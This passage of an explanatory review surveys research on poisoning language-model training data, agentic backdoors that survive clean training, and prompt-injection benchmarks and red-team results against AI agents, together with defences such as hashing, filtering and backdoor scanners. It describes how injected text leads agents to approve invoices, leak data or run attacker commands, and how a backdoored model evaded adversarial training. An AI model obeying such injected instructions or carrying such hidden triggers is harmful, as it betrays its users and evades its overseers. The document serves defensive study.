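The main result is narrow, though. All the pre-training runs from scratch tested one harmless behaviour, producing gibberish, which researchers can measure without fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, a short public statement, says backdoors can leak sensitive data but does not mention that the experiment's backdoor only produced gibberish. A reader could easily conclude that 250 web pages are enough to make a chatbot steal files, but the study contains no evidence for that.

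### From gibberish to an agent's actions

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that fear in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They wanted a backdoor that would make an agent issue a command of the attacker's choice on the user's computer. They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, at most 0.1% of them poisoned. Then they turned each model into an agent through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data.

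They compared two kinds of trigger: a rare string, which the attacker would have to deliver, and ordinary text that could turn up in users' own requests. The following figures are for 0.1% poison and the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents. A prompt counts as a success if the agent wrote the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Parameters | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
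|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Measuring success over thirty-two attempts makes the attack look more effective than measuring it per attempt. On each attempt, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare one. Hu and colleagues defend using thirty-two attempts because an agent in use meets the trigger many times, which is reasonable for a popular product but less so for a company with one assistant. The averages also hide large differences between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, three runs that differed only in their random seed ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

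Poisoned models kept their ordinary abilities. At 4 billion parameters, they averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, and they almost never wrote the command when no trigger was present.

But 0.1% here means about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues went down to 250, they got 0% in all five runs. With the rare trigger, success at the doses in between followed no clear order:

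| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |

Each row is a single run, so some of these differences are probably noise. But results for the same 50,000 documents ranged from 0.6% to 20.8%, which is hard to describe as near-constant.

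Souly and colleagues used documents about eight times as long, so this result doesn't refute theirs. Their 250 documents contain about as many tokens as 2,100 of Hu and colleagues' documents, which makes the rows with 2,500 the fairer comparison. The success rate in those rows was at most 1.4%. Getting a model to write a particular command in the right situation, after three stages of clean training, seems to take far more poisoned data than getting it to produce gibberish after a trigger. Nobody has yet worked out how the number of poisoned documents needed grows with the difficulty of the behaviour.

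### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Souly and colleagues found that adding more clean data did little to weaken a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reported cases in which adding clean data made a backdoor stronger.

In the main experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained a certain name. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the same model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, written without the German instruction in reply to prompts that did not contain the name. The fine-tuned model now answered in German for 72% of the prompts that contained the name and for none of the others. Longer training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone did not produce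 the effect.

This relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. It works only if the two models share the same starting parameters, so an outsider could hardly exploit it through letters. But Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern without subliminal learning. In one case, the poisoned examples were 600 answers with outdated bird names, which can push a model into talking like someone from the nineteenth century. A model trained on those alone used this style in 8.1% of its answers to prompts with the trigger. Adding 20,000 answers with modern bird names raised this to 71.9%.

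Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so nothing in the data shows which of them the behaviour goes with. The model tends to associate the behaviour with the task, and then doesn't show it on other tasks. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger show that the behaviour goes with the trigger. The fine-tuning data in Souly and colleagues included this contrast, because every poisoned example had a counterpart in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger.

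Even with clean data present, a backdoor required a minimum number of poisoned examples. But the finding is a problem for anyone who checks data one supplier at a time. If the company fine-tuned a test model on the hotel's letters alone, it might see nothing wrong. The thousands of honest letters from other hotels are the same kind of document without the hotel's peculiarities, so adding them could provide the contrast the model needs to learn the backdoor.

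Percentages do still matter for availability poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, left backdoors aside and asked how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text as the poisoned share ε of its training data grows. In their pre-training runs the damage followed a power law:

relative increase in perplexity ≈ C · ε^a

The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. This is puzzling because Halder and colleagues prove that if poison shifts the training objective smoothly around the best clean solution, the damage should generally grow as ε², so halving the poisoned share ε would cut the damage to a quarter. They suggest that rare but influential examples in the data violate the smoothness assumption.

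Whatever the exact exponent, developers can reduce damage to a model's general quality by adding clean data, which lowers ε, but they shouldn't rely on this to weaken a backdoor.

### Whether backdoors survive later training

Poisoned pre-training data matters much more if later clean training doesn't remove its effects. The best-known evidence that it may not is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt contained one year as the date and code with exploitable flaws when it contained the next. They then applied the usual safety methods of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which involves searching for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and training the model against them.

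None of these reliably removed the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports this result and adds that adversarial training sometimes made things worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then misbehaved less often in tests that used near matches to the trigger, so it looked safer than it was. The code the model wrote when triggered had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

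Hubinger and colleagues installed their backdoor after pre-training by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. They had full control of the process, so they were not simulating an outsider who plants text on the web. Zhang and colleagues tried the more realistic route of poisoning pre-training data, and their backdoor for making the model comply with harmful requests did not survive ordinary safety training. They note that this contradicts the earlier result, but also that their models had relatively little training and often responded to the trigger with incoherent text. A more capable model might have learned the backdoor properly.

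Later results are just as mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning about 90 examples, 2% of the refusal examples in a fine-tuning set, was enough to give the backdoor a success rate above 90%. Preference training on clean data then disabled the backdoor, and prompts with and without the trigger gave the same range of results. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports a partial effect for agents. In one setting, clean fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter one. Reinforcement learning did not lower these rates further, and they ended at 44% and 55%. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the backdoor with the ordinary trigger remained almost unchanged through all three stages, with a success rate of 92.0% after fine-tuning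 and 92.7% at the end.

This may be partly because clean training mainly removes the behaviour it covers. Safety training consists largely of examples in which a model refuses harmful requests, so it directly opposes a backdoor that makes the model comply. It doesn't cover gibberish or commands that look like routine system maintenance. But this can't fully explain the results, because adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* targeted the unwanted behaviour and didn't reliably remove it.

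The evidence on model size is also mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the reverse for a milder goal, a preference for one company over its competitor. With 0.1% poison, pre-training moved the preference by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest model (65 million parameters) and their largest (1.3 billion). After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. Both studies may be right, since the models Graf and colleagues used are tiny by current standards and a vague preference is very different from a fixed command. The hotel wants only a flattering bias, so the result from Graf and colleagues is more relevant to it, and discouraging, because the larger model kept less of the preference.

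### Whether outsiders can get their text in

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An outsider would have to get it into data that the developer collects and keeps, and the experiments don't show that this is possible.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could gain control of part of an image dataset. Some datasets are distributed only as lists of links, so each user downloads the pictures afresh. Some of the linked domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can choose what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or at least 0.61%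 of FaceScrub, a much older dataset of faces.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" describes an experiment in which researchers bought a few expired domains that had hosted images listed in public training datasets. They served no images from the domains and counted the requests. Over six months they logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To test whether poisoning a very small share of a dataset has an effect, they trained one image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

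A dataset's publisher can fix this weakness fairly simply by including a cryptographic hash of each picture, a kind of fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes. Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of ten datasets, and six adopted the check. Three newer datasets, published after the first version of the paper, still came without hashes.

For text, they studied Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a malicious edit that is live when the page is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. They conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way, a figure Zhang and colleagues cite. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for the first OLMo models, so the altered text would be about 0.27% of the total, well above the 0.1% used in the experiments. This share depends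 heavily on the training mixture, though. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the data used to train Olmo 3.

Pages from general web crawls have to pass filters, which discard the majority of them. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a stranger's comment on someone else's web page would get through. They didn't post anything on real sites. They took stored pages from Common Crawl, swapped existing comments for their own text, and ran the pages through the published filters for Dolma 3. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

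- 3.4% of the sampled pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
- 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for format, language and quality.

The product is 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The rate is low mainly because so many pages don't accept comments. For a page that does, the same figures imply a chance of about 4%. Spam protection that isn't visible in a stored copy of a page would lower that chance, but the estimate ignores it. Text placed through online advertisements would not get in at all, because the advertisements don't appear in the text that crawlers save.

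This is the best available answer for one open set of filters. OpenAI, Anthropic and other commercial developers don't publish theirs, and they may collect different pages, remove more duplicates or give less weight to comments. Graf and colleagues measured how many comments would get through and, separately, what a controlled dose does to a small model, but no one has connected the two results. The 0.1% dose that produced most of the effect in their training runs is a share of tokens, so it isn't comparable to the 0.13% chance that a page gets in.

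Only developers can close that gap, because only they have both the filters and the largest models. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers could do this by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and checking at the end which ones had survived.

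## Tests of prompt injection on models and agents

Unlike a poisoning experiment, a prompt injection test doesn't require a training run, only requests to a finished model, so outsiders can test the most capable commercial systems and have done so millions of times. These tests easily produce percentages, but the percentages for a single model can range from zero to more than 90, and it takes some work to find out what each one measures.

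### How a test works

A test case has a user's task, a hostile instruction in something the system reads while doing that task, and a check of what happened. For the expense assistant, the task might be to list the week's unpaid claims, and the hostile instruction might be a line in a hotel's email telling the assistant to approve an invoice. A program then checks whether the assistant approved the invoice and whether its list matches the correct one.

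The program must also check the list because the attack and the user's task can succeed or fail separately. If the assistant approves the invoice and also delivers a correct list, the employee has no reason to suspect anything. If it ignores the injected instruction but doesn't finish the list, the attack has failed but still disrupted the work. Counting completed tasks also shows when an assistant resists attacks but is useless, since one that never did anything would have an attack success rate of zero.

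When the attacker's goal is an action, a program can check whether the attack succeeded by inspecting a simulated mailbox or bank account. Free text is harder to score. In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2025) scored answers in their BIPIA benchmark with a mix of fixed rules, language detection and a second model as a judge, which can itself make mistakes.

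Researchers can test prompt injection without training a model, so they can run many tests. Yi and colleagues' test set has 86,250 prompts, and running it on their 25 models produces more than two million answers. Souly and colleagues' poisoning study, a large one for its field, trained 72 models. Researchers can also run the same model on the same task with and without the injected text, which avoids the chance differences between two training runs. However, the results soon become outdated because developers keep replacing their models. Attackers can also try out their injections as easily as researchers can test them.

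### What Greshake and colleagues demonstrated

When Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in 2023, they tried it on Bing Chat (Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4), on code-completion tools, and on assistants they had built themselves on GPT-4. They sorted the possible harms into six types taken from conventional computer security:

| Type of harm | What the injected text made a system do |
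|---|---|
| Information gathering | Bing Chat tried to coax users into giving their real names, for the attacker to collect |
| Fraud | Bing Chat told users they had won a gift card and directed them to a page that would ask for their login details |
| Malware | An assistant with access to email passed the injected text on to the user's contacts |
| Intrusion | An assistant fetched new orders from the attacker's server, and another picked up the injection again in a later session from a note it had saved |
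| Manipulated content | Bing Chat gave false summaries and left out news sources that the attacker wanted to hide |
| Availability | Bing Chat became slow or unable to do its job, for example because its searches no longer worked |

Text on a web page influenced Bing Chat even when human visitors could not see it. The attacker did not need to script every step. When told to defend a false claim, the chatbot sometimes searched for more evidence to support it or summarised what it found selectively. Greshake and colleagues expected this to fool users more easily than a phishing email would, because people trust a search engine more than a stranger's message.

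These demonstrations did not include success rates. One success proves that an attack is possible but doesn't show how often it works. The team also had Bing Chat read pages that they opened in the browser themselves, to avoid putting attacks on the public web. This skipped the step of getting a search to return the page, which a real attacker depends on.

### From wrong answers to wrong actions

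Benchmarks measured how often attacks succeeded. In October 2023 Liu and colleagues, whose formal definition of prompt injection appears above, published a benchmark built on seven ordinary language tasks, such as detecting spam and summarising text. They paired each of the seven as the user's task with each of the seven as the attacker's, which gave 49 pairs. They tried five kinds of attack on ten models and measured how well each model performed the attacker's task. Larger models were generally easier to attack.

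Two months later, Yi and colleagues released BIPIA, the first benchmark specifically for indirect injection. It tests models on answering questions about emails, web pages, tables and program code, and on summarizing news articles. The 250 injected instructions range from distractions unrelated to the user's task to advertising, fraud and harmful code. Each appears at the beginning, middle or end of the external text.

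All 25 models followed some of the injected instructions. The average attack success rate was 11.8%, but GPT-4, the most capable model tested, had the highest rate at 31.0%, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo at 26.2%. Across the models, the correlation between success rates and a public ranking of general ability was 0.64. Yi and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at following instructions, including malicious ones. A weak model may resist an attack only because it can't do what the attacker wants, so the lowest rate, 5.3% for the small model ChatGLM-6B, doesn't necessarily mean that model is secure.

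For tasks on code, ability and vulnerability were unrelated. GPT-4 could apparently recognise some of the harmful code and refused to write it.

Small details of an application also affected how often injections succeeded. GPT-4 followed 39.2% of the injected instructions when summarising articles but only 15.2% when answering questions about emails. The summarising prompt ended with the external text, while the others ended with the user's question, which may have reminded the model of its real task. Injections worked best at the end of a document. Instructions related to the user's task also succeeded more often than unrelated ones, at least on the two GPT models. If this carries over to the expense assistant, a hotel could more easily get a flattering recommendation when an employee asks about hotels than make the assistant do something unrelated.

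*InjecAgent*, published by Qiusi Zhan and colleagues in March 2024, tests agents that use tools, whereas BIPIA tested models that could only write text. Its 1,054 cases involve 17 tools that the user needs and 62 that the attacker wants to misuse. Some attacks try to harm the user directly, for example by making an unauthorised payment, and others try to send private data to the attacker. The researchers tested 30 agents. One that ran on GPT-4 with ordinary prompting followed the attacker in 24% of cases, and the rate nearly doubled when a standard phrase was added to reinforce the injected instruction.

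*InjecAgent* uses ready-made text as tool results, so the environment doesn't respond to the agent's actions. *AgentDojo*, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in June 2024, provides four environments that do: an office with email and a calendar, a workplace chat, a bank and a travel agency. It combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. Programs check the state of the environment after each run. In the first tests, agents completed fewer than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases.

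Part of that resistance was probably due to the agents' limited ability. An agent that can't reliably book a trip for its user may also fail at a theft that takes several steps.

### Tailored attacks in the US government's tests

A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a test of an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *AgentDojo*. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A red team, meaning people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, then developed new attacks for this model. They used some of the office tasks to develop the attacks and measured success on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

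Both measurements used the same model and environment. A company that read only the first figure would have concluded that the agent resisted nearly nine in ten attacks.

The institute also repeated its attacks, because a language model samples its tokens at random and the same text can fail on one run and succeed on the next. Over 25 attempts, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The institute also added more serious goals to the benchmark, such as running an attacker's program and stealing data in bulk. It recommended looking at the results for each goal separately, because an average counts sending a harmless email the same as stealing a database.

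### Public competitions

Competitions bring in far more attackers than any laboratory employs. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited the public to attack 22 agents in 44 scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 got an agent to break its rules. In most scenarios, nearly every agent did so within 10 to 100 attempts. These figures combine direct injection, where the attack comes from the user, and indirect injection, where it comes through outside content.

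Gray Swan then ran a competition on indirect injection alone, with results published in 2026. Attackers had to make an agent take a harmful action without any sign of it appearing in the agent's reply to the user. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered tool use, coding and operating a computer. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Some strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and on models from several companies.

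By then, the relation Yi and colleagues had found between ability and vulnerability was weak. Developers had probably started to train their models specifically against injection, so a model's resistance depended more on that training than on its general ability.

The 3.2% is the share of submissions that succeeded. It isn't the chance that a given attack will work, because participants discard bad ideas, copy good ones and switch models when they get stuck. A scenario that took 500 attempts to break lowers the overall rate even though an attack eventually succeeded.

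### Results for the models of 2026

Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, which it built with the UK and US government institutes and with model developers. The version behind the results below has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. Their goals include stealing data, destroying it and making payments. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published these results in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and decided which models to show:

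| Model | Success with 1 attempt | With 10 attempts | With 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company | | | 9.2% |
| Most other companies' models | | | 24% to 53% |

Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because the attacks would fit those models too closely for a fair comparison. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's special protections against injection, while other companies' models ran as offered to the public, possibly with protections. This difference can't explain why the Claude models did better.

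Progress since late 2025 has been large, though the attacks have also changed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that "very strong" attacks in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark had a 33.6% success rate against Opus 4.5 when the attacker had ten attempts. The rates against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures from OpenAI's own tests. In an August 2026 update, direct attacks from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in other models, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded far more often, at 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Indirect attacks may be harder to resist because an agent has to use what it reads in emails and tool results,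 whereas a developer can train a model to rank the system prompt above the user fairly consistently. The two sets of attacks may also differ in strength.

OpenAI's 3.77% and Anthropic's 0.1% don't show how much safer one model is than the other, because each company chose its own tests and the test environments differed. Developers also publish different amounts of detail. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's system card for the earlier GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but did not separate coding from browsing or other uses.

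More recent announcements suggest further improvement. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its system card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) makes the slightly stronger claim that the model is more resistant. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported gains for Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. A cheap model's resistance matters in practice because a company that sorts thousands of invoices a day may well choose one.

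### Why the same model has such different rates

Anthropic also tested its models with Shade, a program from Gray Swan that learns to attack by trial and error. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran it on newer ones in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Later it built a stronger version, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. "Probes" in the table below are an extra safeguard that inspects tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The percentages are shares of all attempts, for models using extended thinking:

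| Model | Earlier attacker | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The success rate against Opus 5 without probes rose from 2.68% to 90.93% because the attacker improved. Opus 5 seemed safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker and much less safe against the stronger one, so a buyer who relied on the earlier results would have ranked the two models wrongly.

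Anthropic considers the test with the stronger attacker a stress test, because the attacker trained on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know exactly what system they face, and repeated attempts may expose them. These are fair reasons not to treat 57% as a forecast. The low numbers from fixed tests aren't reliable forecasts either, because real attackers can use newer attacks than those tests include.

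The table also shows how hard it is to say which model a test has measured. When Fable 5.1's safety filters suspect that a request is related to hacking, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Requests related to biology go to Claude Opus 5. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or on the 2,826 it answered in the test with the stronger attacker. Fable 5.1 may be very resistant, but the filters had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the remaining ones may have been easier to resist. Customers get the combination of models, so the rates in the table are the relevant ones for them.

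Attack success rates also vary with the kind of work the model is doing. In tests where the model operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 twice in 2,800 attempts. But in Gray Swan's benchmark, operating a computer was the weakest area, with a 4.1% success rate after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and none for tool use. The same model therefore looks vulnerable in coding on one test but not on the other. VentureBeat also found a wide spread in Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8. Single attempts succeeded 7.03% of the time in coding, or 2.09% with safeguards, while attacks in a browser succeeded about 31% of the time before safeguards.

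Browser agents with all their safeguards on have produced the most encouraging results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In the September test, which had 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each, no attack succeeded on Fable 5.1 with safeguards, while 2.64% of attempts succeeded without them.

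The September test does not show that the problem is solved. Its attacts came from work against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on newer models, so nobody designed them to get past the newer models or the full set of safeguards. The sample is also small. If no attack succeeds in 110 scenarios, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows for success in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios, which would be a high rate for a product that visits millions of web pages.

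A model's score can change even if the model stays the same. In July, attacks on Opus 5 in Gray Swan's benchmark had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder. By September the figure was 4.8%. In the meantime, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, which is probably the main reason for the difference. Tracking a model's security over time therefore requires knowing which version of the test produced each score.

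### What repeated attempts do to a small success rate

Suppose an attack on the expense assistant works 1% of the time. If p is the chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an assistant resists 99% of prompt injection attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can send it 100 emails has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of succeeding at least once, or about 63%.

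The formula is useful as a warning, but it predicts the published results badly:

| Test | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US government test | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, earlier Shade attacker | 9.26% | 200 | Almost 100% | 77.5% (31 of 40 scenarios) |
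| Sonnet 5 without thinking, coding, earlier Shade attacker | 0.15% | 200 | 26% | 10% (4 of 40 scenarios) |

The reported rate is lower every time, and the gap is much larger after a hundred attempts than after ten, mainly because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. An average of 1% could mean that each of 100 scenarios has a 1% chance of failing, or that one always fails and the other 99 never do. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker would have broken about 63 in the first case and only one in the second. Real tests fall somewhere in between. In general, the chance of success after n attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over the scenarios, where pᵢ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds in scenario i. This average can never exceed the figure from the simple formula.

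So the formula tends to overestimate how many scenarios an attacker can eventually break. But if a company uses the model in a way that resembles the scenario where attacks always succeed, the attacker's first email would be enough. The company learns more from the number of scenarios broken than from the share of attempts that succeed. For Fable 5.1 with probes, the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 12.80% of its attempts but broke 36 of the 40 scenarios.

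In another example VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 5, 2026 system card, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of cases in Anthropic's later computer-use test, so they are probably the shares of test cases that the attacker broke at least once. If so, the safeguards reduced the number of cases broken within 200 attempts from 11 to 8.

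Attempts can also depend on each other. An attacker who sees the results can learn from each failure, which could raise the chance of success above what the formula predicts. This would help a dishonest employee more than a hotel, which rarely sees the assistant's answers. An operator who notices a string of odd messages can lower the chance of success by blocking the sender.

The hotel has only one mailbox to aim at, but a fraudster could send the same email to a thousand companies that use the same assistant. Anthropic's system card warns that, if the attack works at all, such an email would compromise every agent that summarises it. The outcomes wouldn't be independent, because the same model would usually respond in the same way. Each company would see a single strange email, so only someone who could compare all the mailboxes would see the repetition that might expose the attacker.

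## Tests of the defences

Most defences against data poisoning act on the training data or the finished model, while most defences against prompt injection act on the text in the context or on what the system may do after reading it. Different people therefore have to apply them. In the case of the expense assistant, only the developer of the model can filter its pre-training data, and only the company that bought the model can decide what the assistant may do with a stranger's email.

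### Checking and filtering the training data

The simplest check is to compare the hashes of downloaded files with those their publisher listed. Vassilev and colleagues recommend this as a basic protection against the web domain takeovers that Carlini and colleagues studied. Different files practically never share a cryptographic hash, so the check catches essentially every replaced file. It also rejects files that their owners changed for innocent reasons.

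A matching hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since the publisher listed its hash, so a file that was already poisoned passes. A developer that crawls the web has no earlier list of hashes to compare with, and neither does the company when it collects its past expense cases. Vassilev and colleagues also recommend access controls and records of each item's provenance, or where it came from. These records would let the company find every letter from a hotel it had come to distrust, though they don't detect poison.

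Filters are meant to detect the poisoned examples themselves. Blaine Nelson and colleagues, who attacked a spam filter in 2008, also proposed a defence that measures how the filter's accuracy changes when a given message joins the training set, and drops the message if accuracy falls. This suits availability poisoning, but it would probably keep examples that carry a backdoor, since a good backdoor doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy. Repeating the test for every document in a language model's training data would also take too much computation.

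Clustering and outlier detection look for examples that produce unusual activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Poisoned examples share a trigger, so their activations may form a separate group. The developer can then delete those examples and train the network again. According to Vassilev and colleagues, outlier detection of this kind worked well for image classifiers. But Severi and colleagues found two such methods ineffective against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors.

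Small, stealthy poisons are the hardest for any of these filters to find. Vassilev and colleagues see a trade-off for the attacker, since such poisons are also less likely to succeed, but the experiments by Souly and colleagues make this less reassuring. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents and not on their share of the dataset, the poison gets harder to find as datasets grow, without becoming less likely to succeed.

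An imperfect filter would still make poisoning harder. If it caught 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needed 250 in the final dataset would have to get 25,000 into the data it screens. Developers could also tolerate many false alarms, since they already discard most of the pages they crawl. But probably no existing filter comes close to 99% on text. Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poison in a large training corpus may be very difficult.

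Differential privacy limits how much any single example can influence the trained model. This also limits what a few poisoned examples can do, even if no one has identified them. Differential privacy may, however, make the model less accurate.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

A company that buys a model can't filter the data it was trained on, but may be able to examine the model itself. Early methods for image classifiers tried to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a pattern that reliably made the model misclassify test images. That search is impractical for a language model because even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, allows more than 10²² possible five-token triggers. Another approach trains a classifier to tell poisoned models from clean ones, but this requires first training thousands of example models.

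Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to shorten the search. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples more strongly than their clean ones. The team at Microsoft built a scanner that gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training text, using 510 different sampling settings, and collects strings that keep recurring. It then puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and measures three signs of a trigger:

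- The model processes the string almost separately from the question.
- Its output becomes more predictable.
- Its answer departs from what it would normally have written.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates really changes the model's behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output, and five of six with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The researchers also compared their scanner with two others, BAIT and ICLScan, on four families of backdoored models. Their scanner detected 67% to 100% of the models in each family. BAIT detected 43% to 92% in three families and failed to finish within a day on the fourth. ICLScan detected 0% to 67%, even when given the exact backdoor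 behaviour. Both BAIT and ICLScan did worse than their original papers had reported.

Part of a trigger was often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. A scanner can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the whole trigger.

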